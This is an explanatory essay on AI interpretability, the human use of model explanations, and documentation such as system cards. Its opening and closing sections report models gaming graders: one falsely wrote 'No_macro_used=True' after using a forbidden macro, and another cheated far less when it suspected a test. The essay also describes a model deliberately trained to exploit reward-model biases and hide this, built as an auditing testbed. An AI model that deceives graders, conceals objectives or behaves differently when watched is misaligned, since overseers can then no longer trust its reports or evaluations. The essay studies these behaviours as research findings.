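A case from Mythos Preview is more worrying but harder to confirm. The model was told to complete a task without using macros, a kind of programming shortcut. It used one anyway and added a line to its code that read "No_macro_used=True". The descriptions of its activations referred to misleading whoever would grade the work, though its written reasoning never mentioned a grader. Anyone with the transcript could check that the line was false, but the motive is a plausible inference.

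Most recent findings are about whether models behave well only because they recognize a test. If they do, every good result in a system card is less reassuring. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took descriptions of 50 random tokens from each of many conversations with Claude Opus 4.6, and flagged a conversation if any of its 50 descriptions referred to an evaluation. This method flagged two of 50 real coding sessions, both of which were about designing evaluations. It flagged more than 5% of conversations in ten of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those ten the model had never mentioned a test in writing.

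These percentages are useful for comparing tests but don't measure how strongly a model "believes" it is in one. The team acknowledges that its rule of flagging a conversation if the description of any one of 50 sampled tokens mentions a test is arbitrary. In a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail, the method flagged fewer conversations than the number in which the model wrote about being tested. Those remarks took up a small part of a very long answer, so a random sample of tokens often missed them. Even the descriptions of tokens next to the remarks did not mention a test.

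Later cards contain similar findings. For Claude Mythos 5, released in June 2026, Anthropic reported that the model sometimes took reckless actions and that its internal activity indicated it was aware they were transgressive. For Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic found that the model's activations largely distinguished tests from real use, but that this had so far affected its behavior only modestly.

For the November model card of Claude Mythos 5.2, an investigator with interpretability tools examined each conversation from an automated audit, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that internal signs of recognizing a test were connected with a concrete choice the model made. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of conversations, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema (2026), a pseudonymous writer, objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation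 awareness* that the card doesn't give the size or direction of the effect. Readers therefore can't tell whether the model behaved better or worse in those conversations than it would have otherwise, and they need to know this to interpret the rest of the safety results. The 43% also depends on the judgments of the investigator and the judge, so it is a less direct measurement than a percentage might suggest.

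### Searching for a planted objective

Researchers usually can't check whether a tool has found a model's real motives, because nobody knows them. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues addressed this problem by training a model to have a hidden objective, so that investigators could practice looking for it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues described the model and used it to compare tools.

The model is a version of Claude Haiku 3.5. Its makers first trained it on invented documents about a fictional University of Oxford study, which listed 52 biases supposedly shared by reward models, the software that scores a language model's answers during training. Some of the biases were harmless, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes, and others were dangerous, such as an aversion to telling people to see a doctor. The makers then trained the model to act on 47 of the biases and conceal that it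 was doing so. An investigator succeeds only by discovering that the model's odd habits exploit what it has learned about errors in reward models.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave this task to AI agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. All the agents could talk to the model, and groups of them also had different combinations of a sparse autoencoder, a natural language autoencoder and a search tool for the training data.

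| Access to training data | What helped the agents find the cause |
|---|---|
| None | Descriptions from the natural language autoencoder; the sparse autoencoder did not help reliably |
| Only the first stage, which included the invented documents | Searching the data; the descriptions added nothing |
| All stages | Descriptions improved on search alone; the sparse autoencoder did not help |

Some agents succeeded without access to the training data, although success in earlier work on this model had depended heavily on it. The sparse autoencoder contained features for individual habits, including one for chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connected them. Agents with all the training data tended to assume that the cause lay in the later stages and searched mainly there. They did worse than agents with data from only the first stage.

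Two of the team's choices probably made the task easier for its own method. First, it trained both autoencoders at a layer where other researchers had already found a feature related to the hidden objective. When it trained the natural language autoencoder at a later layer, the descriptions included some of the individual biases but nothing about reward models. Someone auditing an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to choose. Second, the team changed the grading rules to give more credit for evidence from inside the model, because it thought the earlier rules had undervalued such evidence. The change may be fair, but it favors tools that supply such evidence. The descriptions helped agents explain the habits but did not significantly increase the number of habits they found.

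### Limits of the dictionaries

A sparse autoencoder leaves part of each activation unexplained. EleutherAI, a research group, reported this as one obstacle when it tried to replace a model's internal activity with simulations based on written labels. Its autoencoder reproduced the activations imperfectly even before anyone added labels. The missing part may matter even when the average error is small, because something rare in the training text adds little to that average, and a hidden objective may well be rare.

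The dictionary also depends on the text used to train it. In an earlier study of the model with the planted objective, Bricken and colleagues found that agents could succeed with a sparse autoencoder whose training data included the invented documents, but failed with one whose training data did not. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that such a dictionary may be partly a complicated way to search its own training data. If so, it would be much less help to an auditor who doesn't already have the incriminating documents.

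Features can also have misleading gaps. A feature labeled "medication" might not activate on the word "penicillin" because a separate penicillin feature activates instead. Researchers call this *feature absorption*. Someone who looked only at the first feature could wrongly conclude that the model didn't recognize penicillin as a drug. Google DeepMind used a newer training method called Matryoshka for Gemma Scope 2, which reduces the problem. Researchers can also use SynthSAEBench to test autoencoders on 16,000 artificial features for which they know the correct answers.

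The most serious objection to sparse autoencoders is that simpler methods often do the same jobs at least as well. One alternative is a *linear probe*, a basic classifier trained on activations from labeled examples to detect one particular thing. Another is to take the difference between the average activations for two kinds of text and use it to change the model's behavior. AxBench, a 2025 comparison from Stanford, found that even simple baselines outperformed sparse autoencoders at steering language models. Google DeepMind's interpretability team has since given basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority, though it still hopes that its dictionaries will be useful to others.

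The usual objection to probes is that they can detect only what someone has thought to look for. A hospital that wants to know whether its assistant recognizes mentions of allergies can collect examples and train a probe, but a team investigating why a model suddenly writes in Russian might never think to test for a faulty translation in the training data. This limitation is a good reason to use methods that don't need a target chosen in advance, though so far it supports using natural language autoencoders more than sparse ones. The sparse autoencoder was little help in the hidden-objective task, which required this kind of discovery.

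Besides producing false details, the newer method requires a lot of computation. It generates about 500 tokens to describe a single activation, so describing every token of a 10,000-token conversation would take about five million. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to do this for a longer conversation. Sparse autoencoders and probes need less computation and, because they are much simpler calculations, leave less room for invented details. Investigators can therefore form a hypothesis from the descriptions and test it with other methods, as the team did with the arithmetic answer.

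### Who can look inside

Almost anyone can try these tools on a small open model. Neuronpedia works in a web browser, and circuit-tracer can analyze a two-billion-weight Gemma model on free cloud hardware. Larger models require more money or a service like NDIF. Interpreting the results takes training, so a hospital committee would probably need to hire someone. That person could repeat another researcher's experiment, try a different dictionary or dispute a label, as long as the assistant was built on a model with public weights, such as one from the Gemma or Qwen families.

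Nobody outside the developer can look inside Claude, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini unless the company grants special access, and even that may not include the activations. When METR (2026), an independent evaluator, assessed Claude Mythos 5.2's research abilities before its release, it relied on ordinary access to the model's answers and on information from Anthropic. Anthropic could also review and edit METR's summary before METR approved the final text. The Norwegian research institute Simula points out in its *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that some headline results depend on Anthropic's internal test systems or on settings the public can't use. It adds that this is common among leading developers and that Anthropic provides more information than OpenAI and Google on some matters.

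Readers of a system card therefore have to trust a developer's account of what it found inside a closed model, just as they do for its training data. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have published their code and trained versions for several open models, so outsiders can test the method, but not its most striking results, which are about Claude. In one, a user asked for an odd number while a separate instruction offered a reward for even ones. Claude almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The team found that this behavior did not seem to recur through Anthropic's public service, so outsiders may be unable to reproduce the answer, let alone inspect the activations that led to it.

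## Do users of interpretability packages understand the output?

A chart of feature scores can be faithful to a model and still mislead the person reading it. Researchers have mainly tested data scientists, the packages' intended users, on how well they read such charts.

### Eleven data scientists and a false spike

In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues interviewed six data scientists about common problems in their work, then built those problems into a test for 11 others at a large technology company. Each participant received data from the 1994 US census, a model that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000, and a short tutorial on one package. Six used InterpretML's additive model, whose curves people can read directly. The other five used SHAP to explain a model built from decision trees. The two models were about equally accurate.

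Kaur and colleagues asked a question about each problem and counted the problem as noticed if the participant showed any confusion or suspicion, or asked for more testing.

| Problem | How it appeared in the test | Noticed by |
|---|---|---|
| Old data | A question about whether a model trained on 1994 data would work today | 10 of 11 |
| Too little evidence | A request to improve the model by looking at 20 wrong predictions | 8 of 11 |
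| Badly filled gaps | Age changed to 38, the average, for a tenth of the high earners | 4 of 11 |
| Repeated information | Education included as two separate features | 3 of 11 |
| Arbitrary categories | Weekly working hours sorted into four broad groups | 3 of 11 |
| Duplicate categories | "Federal Employee," "Federal Worker" and "Federal Govt." treated as different kinds of job | 1 of 11 |

Participants noticed an average of 2.5 of the six problems according to the paper, though the counts in its table give 2.6. Either figure overstates how much the packages helped, because people could recognise two of the problems, 30-year-old data and conclusions based on only 20 cases, without a chart. The other four problems were in the data and affected the charts, and participants noticed them in 11 of 44 possible instances.

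The change to the age column made the model treat being exactly 38 as a strong sign of high income, which appeared as a spike in the charts. One participant saw the spike and said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Another ran a statistical test, found that it agreed with SHAP, and gave the highest possible confidence ratings. The test could not have exposed the error because it used the same altered data.

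On a scale of 1 to 7, participants rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 on average, and their confidence that the explanations were reasonable at 5.0. Several trusted the packages because they were public and popular. One admitted to not fully understanding SHAP scores but assumed the package displayed them for a reason. Another trusted the package more because no other tool had offered such charts. Two participants, however, made little use of the charts and didn't regard them as explanations.

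Everyone in this test had a package, so it can't show whether the packages made people better or worse at finding problems.

### A survey with rearranged charts

Kaur and colleagues next surveyed 197 people with machine-learning experience, using the same data and models. Participants saw images of the charts instead of exploring the data themselves. About half saw charts from InterpretML and half from SHAP. Within each group, about half saw charts in which the researchers had rearranged the feature names so that the least influential features appeared most important.

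People who saw the additive model's charts answered more factual questions about them correctly, felt more confident that they understood the charts and found the task less tiring. Two of the researchers, Nori and Jenkins, had introduced InterpretML, so they had an interest in this result. However, the team had registered its comparisons in advance.

The rearranged charts made people less confident in the model, especially those using InterpretML. But they did not make people significantly less confident that the explanations were reasonable, more likely to voice suspicion, or less willing to call the model ready for use. Across the whole survey, only 18.3% of respondents rated the model's readiness low, and 14.2% were neutral.

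Participants' comments help explain this. Most judged the model's readiness by intuition from earlier projects, and some pointed to its performance figures. Others made up explanations to fit the chart. One person, who had seen the genuine charts, said that widowed people earn more because they are likely to inherit assets. People can invent such explanations for almost any ranking, so a plausible chart is weak evidence that the model is sound.

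Few people knew what the scores on the charts meant. On charts of individual predictions, 5.6% accurately described the score axis, and 1.9% did so for each of the other two kinds of chart. About half misunderstood the axis completely, often mistaking the score for the model's prediction. Someone can correctly name the third most important feature by reading its label without knowing what "important" means on the chart.

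More experienced participants read the charts more accurately and were more reluctant to use the model. But the correlations between experience and confidence were weak (−0.17 and −0.27), and some very experienced participants saw nothing wrong.

### Better answers without a package

In *Interpretability Gone Bad*, Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024) added the missing comparison group, which had an ordinary programming notebook with no ready-made explanations. They gave all 119 machine-learning practitioners in the study an altered version of the income data and five multiple-choice questions about the data and the model. Two of the other groups had charts from InterpretML or SHAP, and two had interactive tools that let users edit cases and compare groups.

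| What participants had | Correct answers | Time (minutes) | Mental effort (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary notebook | 59% | 20 | 4.2 |
| InterpretML charts | 44% | 4 | 3.3 |
| SHAP charts | 42% | 5 | 3.5 |
| Microsoft's Explanation Dashboard | 41% | 3 | 4.5 |
| Google's What-If Tool | 42% | 5 | 4.7 |

Each question had five options, two of which counted as correct, so someone guessing at random would score 40% on average. People with ready-made explanations scored barely higher.

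The wrong options were tempting, though. In one question, participants saw a chart of the feature scores for a person and had to work out what the model had predicted by adding up the positive and negative scores. One wrong option was that the prediction was low because of a single large negative bar, which showed the model's starting value.

The researchers attribute the results to *bounded rationality*, the idea that people have limited time and attention, so they settle for an answer that seems good enough. Participants could quickly get such an answer from the simple charts. The researchers had hoped that interactive tools would make people think longer, but participants found the tools tiring and spent no more time on the questions. People with the ordinary notebook read more documentation and wrote more of their own code.

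That group could still obtain explanations. The notebook included code for ranking the features, and participants could click on hints, one of which contained a chart of feature scores. The experiment therefore compares ready-made explanations with ones that people had to get themselves, rather than with none. Everyone received $25 regardless of how well they did, so they had little reason to spend longer on the task. People might have studied the charts more carefully if a serious decision had depended on them.

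Participants who were less confident in their answers tended to be more accurate, so studies that ask only whether people like an explanation can be misleading. In *Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection*, for example, 11 of 12 cardiologists agreed that a report based on SHAP increased their trust in a heart-rhythm model. This result doesn't show whether they would catch the model's mistakes.

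### Visible workings and unusual cases

In the experiments by Kaur and colleagues, people had to understand a model. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether seeing a model's workings helped people make a decision with it. In four experiments, 3,800 members of the public estimated apartment prices in New York with a model's help.

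The first experiment divided 1,250 participants into five groups. Four groups had a model that used either two features or eight, with its formula either visible or hidden. The fifth group had no model. Everyone saw the same facts about each apartment, and the four groups with a model saw the same predicted price, so only the presentation of the model differed among them. Participants practiced on 10 apartments, learning the real price of each, and then estimated the prices of 12 more.

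People who saw the two-feature formula were best at guessing what the model would predict. Yet on ordinary apartments, they followed its predictions no more closely than people who used an eight-feature model with its workings hidden. Following the model more closely would have improved their estimates, because it was more accurate than they were.

The researchers chose the last apartment so that the model would price it far too high. It had three bathrooms but only one bedroom, and the formula added $350,000 for every bathroom. People who could see the formula corrected the price less than people who could not. Another 750 people showed the same pattern when the researchers cut prices to typical US levels. Results for a less extreme apartment, with two bathrooms and one bedroom, were mixed.

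Two changes removed the harm from showing people the formula. In the third experiment, 1,000 people estimated every price before they learned that there would be a model. Those who later saw the formula were no worse at correcting the model's mistakes than those who didn't. In the fourth, the study warned some of the 800 participants that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Seeing the formula again made people correct less if they had no warning, but made no significant difference if they had one. People in general also moved further from the model's inflated price when they were warned.

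Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the numbers in the formula distracted people from the apartment itself. Their results support measures such as having software flag unusual cases and asking users for their own judgment first. The third experiment changed several things at once, though, so it doesn't prove that estimating first was what helped.

Seeing the model's formula did help the researchers themselves. They read it, saw that it overvalued bathrooms, and used that to design the trap. A hospital committee could look for weak points in a sepsis model in the same way.

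### Experiments with clinicians

Results are mixed for clinicians, who might use explanations better than most people because they know their subject well. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone and 87.7% with the AI's prediction. Adding a map of the image regions that influenced the prediction raised this to 88.5%, not a significant further gain. The review rated only eight studies, or 15.7% of those it covered, as having a low risk of bias.

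*Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) summarizes a more positive result from an experiment by Prinster and colleagues. Radiologists were more accurate with explanations that pointed to features of the particular image than with explanations based on typical examples. They were also more receptive to the AI's advice, largely without realizing it. The experiment compared the two kinds of explanation with each other, so it shows that the format matters but not how much either kind adds to a prediction given without an explanation.

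*Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (2026) cites a randomized study by Jabbour and colleagues in which advice from a deliberately biased model made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, and standard explanations did not prevent the drop in accuracy.

Users' experience seems to affect both the benefits and the risks of explanations. *Assessing the Real-World Utility* cites a 2023 study in which less experienced clinicians gained the most from explanations and experts gained nothing significant. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) describes experiments by Xu and colleagues on diagnosing skin conditions, which used several kinds of explanation, some written by language models. Laypeople were more inclined to follow the AI uncritically, while experienced physicians were better at resisting wrong advice. These findings are consistent, since people who know less have more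 to gain from correct advice and are less able to spot bad advice.

### Explanations written by language models

A language model can explain its advice in fluent sentences, which are easier to read than a SHAP chart. But with both, the main risk is that people may follow the advice more often without getting better at telling whether it is right.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) measured *appropriate reliance*, which means following correct advice and overriding incorrect advice. Written explanations raised it by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. When the advice was right, people followed it 74.6% of the time with an explanation and 69.9% without one. When it was wrong, they corrected it 37.7% of the time with an explanation and 40.0% without one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. So the improvement came from people following correct advice more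 often.

A study of 46 physicians, *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), found a much larger effect in both directions. The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% with advice from a language model. The next table covers the cases in which the physician and the model disagreed, and compares advice with and without a supporting citation.

| Situation | Without a supporting citation | With a supporting citation |
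|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, model right | 34% adopted the correct advice | 77% adopted it |
| Physician right, model wrong | 92% resisted the wrong advice | 35% resisted it |

On these figures, citations therefore help only if the model is right in more than 57% of its disagreements with physicians. If it were right in 80% of them, physicians would end up with the right answer about 69% of the time with citations and 46% without. If it were right in only 30%, the figures would be about 48% with citations and 75% without. This calculation assumes that either the physician or the model is right in every disagreement, and that advice with a citation is otherwise the same as advice without one. The second assumption may not hold for real advice, since answers to some questions may be easier to support than answers to others.

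Making explanations more persuasive does not solve this problem. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), 24 of 80 people who saw only an AI's prediction were more accurate than the AI. A similar share did so with a neutral explanation, but fewer did with explanations designed to be either more persuasive or less persuasive.

### What separates the successes from the failures

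The largest recent summary moderately supports explanations. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and combine 420 papers on people working with generative AI. On average, people did about half a standard deviation better with AI than alone, and the gain was larger when the AI gave an explanation. However, people working with AI did about a third of a standard deviation worse than the better of the two working alone. The result for explanations is exploratory, and the studies with explanations may have differed from the others in other ways.

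This is compatible with the poor understanding that Kaur and colleagues found. If a model is usually right, anything that makes people follow it more often will raise their average score, whether or not they understand it. A hospital's overall results could improve while its doctors became worse at catching the model's occasional serious mistakes.

People seem to do better with AI explanations when they find out afterwards what the right answer was. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-analyzed 74 studies from an earlier review by Vaccaro and colleagues. They compared people working with AI against either the person or the AI alone, whichever did better. In studies that gave explanations but no feedback on outcomes, the combination did 0.31 standard deviations worse. In studies that gave both, it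 did 0.30 better, but the range of uncertainty included no benefit. Only ten of the 74 studies gave feedback, and none varied it experimentally, so the evidence for its effect is tentative.

Feedback also teaches people only about the kinds of cases they see. In the apartment experiments, participants learned real prices during practice, but only for ordinary apartments, which did not prepare them for an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms.

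An explanation also has to contain something useful that the person doesn't already know. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) re-analyzed two earlier experiments. Explanations improved people's ability to spot deceptive text but did little to help them judge whether a text was positive or negative, where they added almost nothing to what people could already tell from reading the text. The paper recommends first testing people without explanations to find out what they are missing.

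Finally, people need an easy way to check the advice. *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* cites work by Vasconcelos and colleagues, who found that explanations reduce blind trust when they make checking the answer easier than accepting it. If a sepsis alert names a recent antibiotic order, a doctor can open the record and see why a colleague placed it, but a score of 0.12 for heart rate gives the doctor nothing comparable to check.

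### From data scientists to other stakeholders

Some of Kaur and colleagues' findings probably apply widely. If most people with machine-learning experience can't say what a SHAP score measures, a loan officer or a patient is unlikely to do better with the same chart. The study's participants also had a tutorial, which many people who read these charts at work will never see.

The failure to find faults in the data is harder to generalize, because most stakeholders never have to look for them. It applies most directly to auditors, whose job includes finding such faults. A doctor doesn't need to notice that a dataset lists the same employer three times. The doctor may also notice medical oddities that a data scientist would miss.

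Most of these experiments also tested people working alone. A colleague who knew the census data might have questioned the spike at 38. *Human Factors in Model Interpretability* (Hong, Hullman and Bertini, 2020) reports interviews with 22 practitioners from 20 companies, which found that the people who build a model, try to break it or use its output often work out together what it is doing. *Understanding Data Scientists' use of Explainability and Interpretability tools* (Baghele, 2021), a thesis project at the bank ING, describes a small study similar to the one with 11 data scientists. Some participants said they would need to talk to other stakeholders before trusting an explanation.

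Deadlines at work also give people a reason to accept the first plausible answer. In *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits*, Deng, Nagireddy and colleagues (2022) watched 11 practitioners use software that measures differences in how a model treats groups, and surveyed 56 others. They attributed misuse of the software largely to a lack of time for fairness work.

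None of these experiments tested loan officers, who would also have trouble getting the feedback that seems to help. A lender learns whether approved applicants repay, but not whether the people it refused would have repaid. Refused applicants, unlike loan officers, can't choose whether to follow the model. A good test for them would measure whether an explanation helped them find an error in their records or make a change that led to approval.

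## When does documentation give false assurance?

Data scientists have often trusted charts they misread, and critics fear that datasheets and system cards similarly give people *false assurance*, meaning confidence that comes from a document but isn't supported by the evidence. Their argument assumes that makers choose what to report, that readers take the existence of a report as a sign of care, and that nobody checks the contents. If all three are true, a careless maker can be trusted as much as a careful one just for writing something.

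### How far the premises hold

Makers choose what to report. Most model cards on Hugging Face leave out limitations, the largest companies say little about training data, and even legally required summaries can be vague. But makers sometimes report unflattering facts too. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm due to misaligned behavior from "very low" to "low", citing recent incidents in which its models had misbehaved.

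There is less evidence about how people respond to a document's existence alone, and the closest comes from privacy policies. In a 2014 Pew Research Center survey, 52% of US internet users wrongly believed that a company with a privacy policy must keep their information confidential. One engineer in Boyd's experiment made a similar assumption about a datasheet, but then read it critically. In a test that Bogucka and colleagues describe, a short model card slightly lowered readers' trust in the AI. False assurance from a document's existence is therefore most plausible among people who know about the document but never open it.

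It is more defensible to say that people often start relying on an AI system before anyone independent has checked it thoroughly than to say that nobody checks. Most hospitals that use predictive AI say they have tested at least some of their models, and outside organizations examine many leading models before release. But these organizations often depend on the maker. For example, METR evaluated Claude Mythos 5.2 under an unpaid agreement with Anthropic and judged it a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. It based this judgment partly on what Anthropic had told it in a questionnaire and an interview.

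### A sepsis score that did not carry over

Epic sells records software to many US hospitals and also supplied them with a model for predicting sepsis. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model without independent validation, according to 2 Minute Medicine. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), a University of Michigan study, found that the model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases. The study also measured how well the model's scores separated patients with sepsis from the rest.

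The measure, the *area under the curve*, is the chance that the model scores a random hospital stay with sepsis higher than a random stay without it. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect model gets 1. Epic's fact sheet gave a range of 0.76 to 0.83, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic’s widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds*. The Michigan researchers got 0.63 on data from 38,455 hospital stays, 7% of them with sepsis. Epic's figures imply that the model would put 17 to 24 of every 100 such pairs of stays in the wrong order, and the Michigan figure implies 37.

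The model also raised many false alarms. At the alarm setting the researchers studied, it flagged 6,971 hospital stays, and the patient had sepsis in only 843 of them, about one in eight.

In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that Epic and his team defined the onset of sepsis differently. Epic relied on billing codes, which he considered too imprecise to be clinically meaningful. The Michigan team also left out scores that the model produced after a clinician had intervened.

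A model's measured performance can depend heavily on when its predictions are made. In 2024, Fahad Kamran and colleagues, also at Michigan, reported that Epic's model had an area under the curve of 0.87 when they used scores from the whole hospital stay, but 0.62 when they used only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. Late in a stay, a model can do well by picking up signs that doctors already suspect sepsis, such as an antibiotic order. A high figure can therefore be correct but give a hospital little evidence about whether the tool will provide an early warning.

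Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports that Epic disputed the 2021 study. One of Epic's objections was that hospitals are supposed to tune the model before using it. Choosing a different alarm setting could reduce false alarms or missed cases, but it would not change the area under the curve, which depends only on how the model ranks patients. Retraining the model on a hospital's own records could improve the ranking. In 2022, the health news site STAT reported that Epic was introducing a new version for hospitals to train on their own data, with a different definition of sepsis onset and less reliance on antibiotic orders. The area under the curve of 0.63 describes the older version, so a hospital considering the newer one needs a new test.

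The case also supports the first reply to the critics, that a written claim gives outsiders something to contradict. The researchers could show that the model did worse than Epic had reported because Epic had put its figure in writing. Epic then changed features that critics had singled out, though the timing alone doesn't prove that the study was the reason. The correction came only after hundreds of hospitals had adopted the model, and it required a university with tens of thousands of records.

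It is less clear that the fact sheet gave hospitals their confidence. Nobody seems to have asked the buyers, and many may have chosen the model because it came with their records software. A charge of false assurance requires showing both that the evidence was weaker than the document suggested and that the document reassured buyers. This case proves only the first, as do the other three cases below.

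### What the LAION-5B datasheet did not reveal

A document can also omit the most important fact about a dataset. In 2022 the German nonprofit LAION released LAION-5B, a list of 5.85 billion links to images on the web, with captions. Developers used parts of it to train the image generator Stable Diffusion. The paper introducing the dataset won an award at NeurIPS, and its datasheet warned that the collection contained sexually explicit and disturbing material. LAION had also used software to estimate how likely each image was to be unsafe.

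In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported 3,226 entries of suspected child sexual abuse material in LAION's dataset. Outside organizations had confirmed 1,008. Thiel could not legally collect and look through the images, so he used LAION's own safety estimates to select suspicious links and had software check them against digital fingerprints of known abuse images. The true number was probably higher, because many links no longer worked and fingerprints miss new images.

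The suspected entries made up about one in 1.8 million of the total. If LAION's staff had checked 10,000 random images, they would have had less than a 1% chance of seeing one of them. They could have carefully checked a sample, answered every datasheet question honestly and still missed the images, because finding them took a search aimed at this particular crime.

LAION had reason to carry out such a search, because an October 2021 audit of its smaller, earlier dataset by Abeba Birhane and two colleagues had found pornography and images of rape. A general warning about explicit material covers both lawful nudity and evidence of a crime, so a developer would not have known from the datasheet that downloading the images could be illegal.

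LAION withdrew both datasets after Thiel's report. In August 2024 it released a new version without 2,236 links that it had matched to lists from Stanford and child protection organizations. This removed known material, but some other material may have remained, and the new release did not affect the copies people had already downloaded or the models they had trained.

Another reply to the critics is that writing documentation changes how makers behave. In this case, the makers answered the questions, acknowledged the explicit material and released the dataset anyway. Outside audits had more effect, both here and in the earlier case of Tiny Images, another large image dataset. *Automating Ambiguity* (Birhane, 2021) describes how an audit led to its withdrawal.

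Thiel's search relied on links and safety estimates that LAION had published. Outsiders can't search the private image collections of companies such as OpenAI and Google the same way. Those collections might be better or worse, and the companies avoid this kind of scandal partly by keeping the data secret.

### One country's labels in a careful collection

A description can be accurate for a whole collection but too coarse for someone who needs one part of it. *Listening to Affected Communities to Define Extreme Speech* (Maronikolakis, Wisiorek and colleagues, 2022) introduced a set of 20,297 hostile social media posts from Brazil, Germany, India and Kenya. Local fact-checkers collected the posts and labeled each as derogatory, exclusionary (roughly, inciting discrimination) or dangerous (roughly, inciting violence). The paper includes a full data statement in the format that Bender and Friedman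 proposed.

To test the labels, the team showed posts to a second fact-checker without revealing the first one's choice. Two people can often agree by luck. If each of them calls 90% of posts derogatory and picks those posts at random, they will agree on 82% of them. Researchers therefore use Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

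A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The paper gives the observed agreement and kappa for each country, so readers can calculate the chance agreement from the formula.

| Country | Observed agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 68% | 51% | 0.35 |
| Kenya | 58% | 52% | 0.13 |
| India | 40% | 32% | 0.11 |
| Brazil | 86% | 85% | 0.08 |

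In Kenya, the fact-checkers did about 6 percentage points better than chance, out of a possible 48. The Brazilian figures look excellent only before adjusting for chance.

In August 2026, Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru drew attention to the Kenyan figure in *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets*. They audited safety datasets in Hausa, Swahili and French, treating each language in each dataset as a separate "slice". Kenya's 0.13 was the lowest agreement among the 25 slices, though only six had their own agreement figure. The audit did not cover Portuguese or Hindi, so it missed the even lower scores for Brazil and India in the same collection.

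Maronikolakis and colleagues disclosed the problem, but not in the data statement, which contains no agreement figures. They give an overall kappa of 0.23 in the main text and the results by country in an appendix, where they call Kenya's scores acceptable. Kenya did do better on another measure of agreement in the same table. The language labels are also coarse. Only 405 of the 5,181 Kenyan posts are entirely in Swahili, while 2,081 mix it with English and the rest are in English. A developer could truthfully write on a model card that a filter's test data included Swahili, but readers would probably assume there was much more of it than there was.

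The fact-checkers had only difficult distinctions to make, because the collection has no neutral posts, so their low agreement doesn't mean they were careless. The two in Kenya also disagreed about whether the Kikuyu and Kalenjin, powerful ethnic groups, counted as minorities, and the team added a new category to settle this. Onuoha and colleagues suspect that the three labels don't match distinctions local people would make. Agreement between the Kenyan fact-checkers was only 43% on posts that needed removal, so a filter trained on these labels would partly learn one person's view of what to take down.

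Onuoha and colleagues found a similar problem in a benchmark covering ten African languages, whose makers had set a minimum translation score of 70. Its Swahili policy documents scored 93.30, but the makers also released the Hausa ones despite their scoring only 66.37. In Hausa datasets, poor translation also tended to coincide with narrow coverage and restricted access. Each dataset's description could be accurate, but a reader who considered each statement separately would underestimate how unreliable the Hausa data were as a whole.

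Onuoha and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in their audit. One person rated each slice, and they did not measure how often a second person would have agreed. They also say they could find many of the gaps only because the makers had been unusually open. Without the table in the appendix, nobody could have criticized the Kenyan figure. This further supports the reply that disclosure gives outsiders something to test, but it also means that candid makers attract more criticism than secretive ones.

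### Models that suspect a test

Even a well-run and fully reported test may reveal little about how a model will act in real use, because some models can recognize tests. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

The 96% figure measures how often the model suspected a test, not how often the suspicion changed its behavior. A model that always suspected a test, even in ordinary use, and always behaved the same way would be no less predictable. The figure also can't be compared directly with Anthropic's 43% for the same model, which counts only conversations where the suspicion seemed to affect a choice. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* quotes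 an earlier figure of about 29% for Claude Mythos Preview, which comes from a third measurement.

A small experiment measured how telling a model that it is being tested affects its behavior. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2, the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 but with stronger safeguards, a task designed to tempt it to cheat. The model took the forbidden shortcut in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when peralice added a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behavior. The same line barely affected the previous model, Fable 5.1, whose rate fell from 57% to 53%. The work took only a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. The added line was also much more obvious than most clues in a real test.

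Suppose a model cheats in 7% of cases when it suspects a test and in 34% when it doesn't. If it suspects 96% of tests, its developer will measure a cheating rate of about 8%. The developer could report this figure honestly, but the rate in ordinary use might be four times as high.

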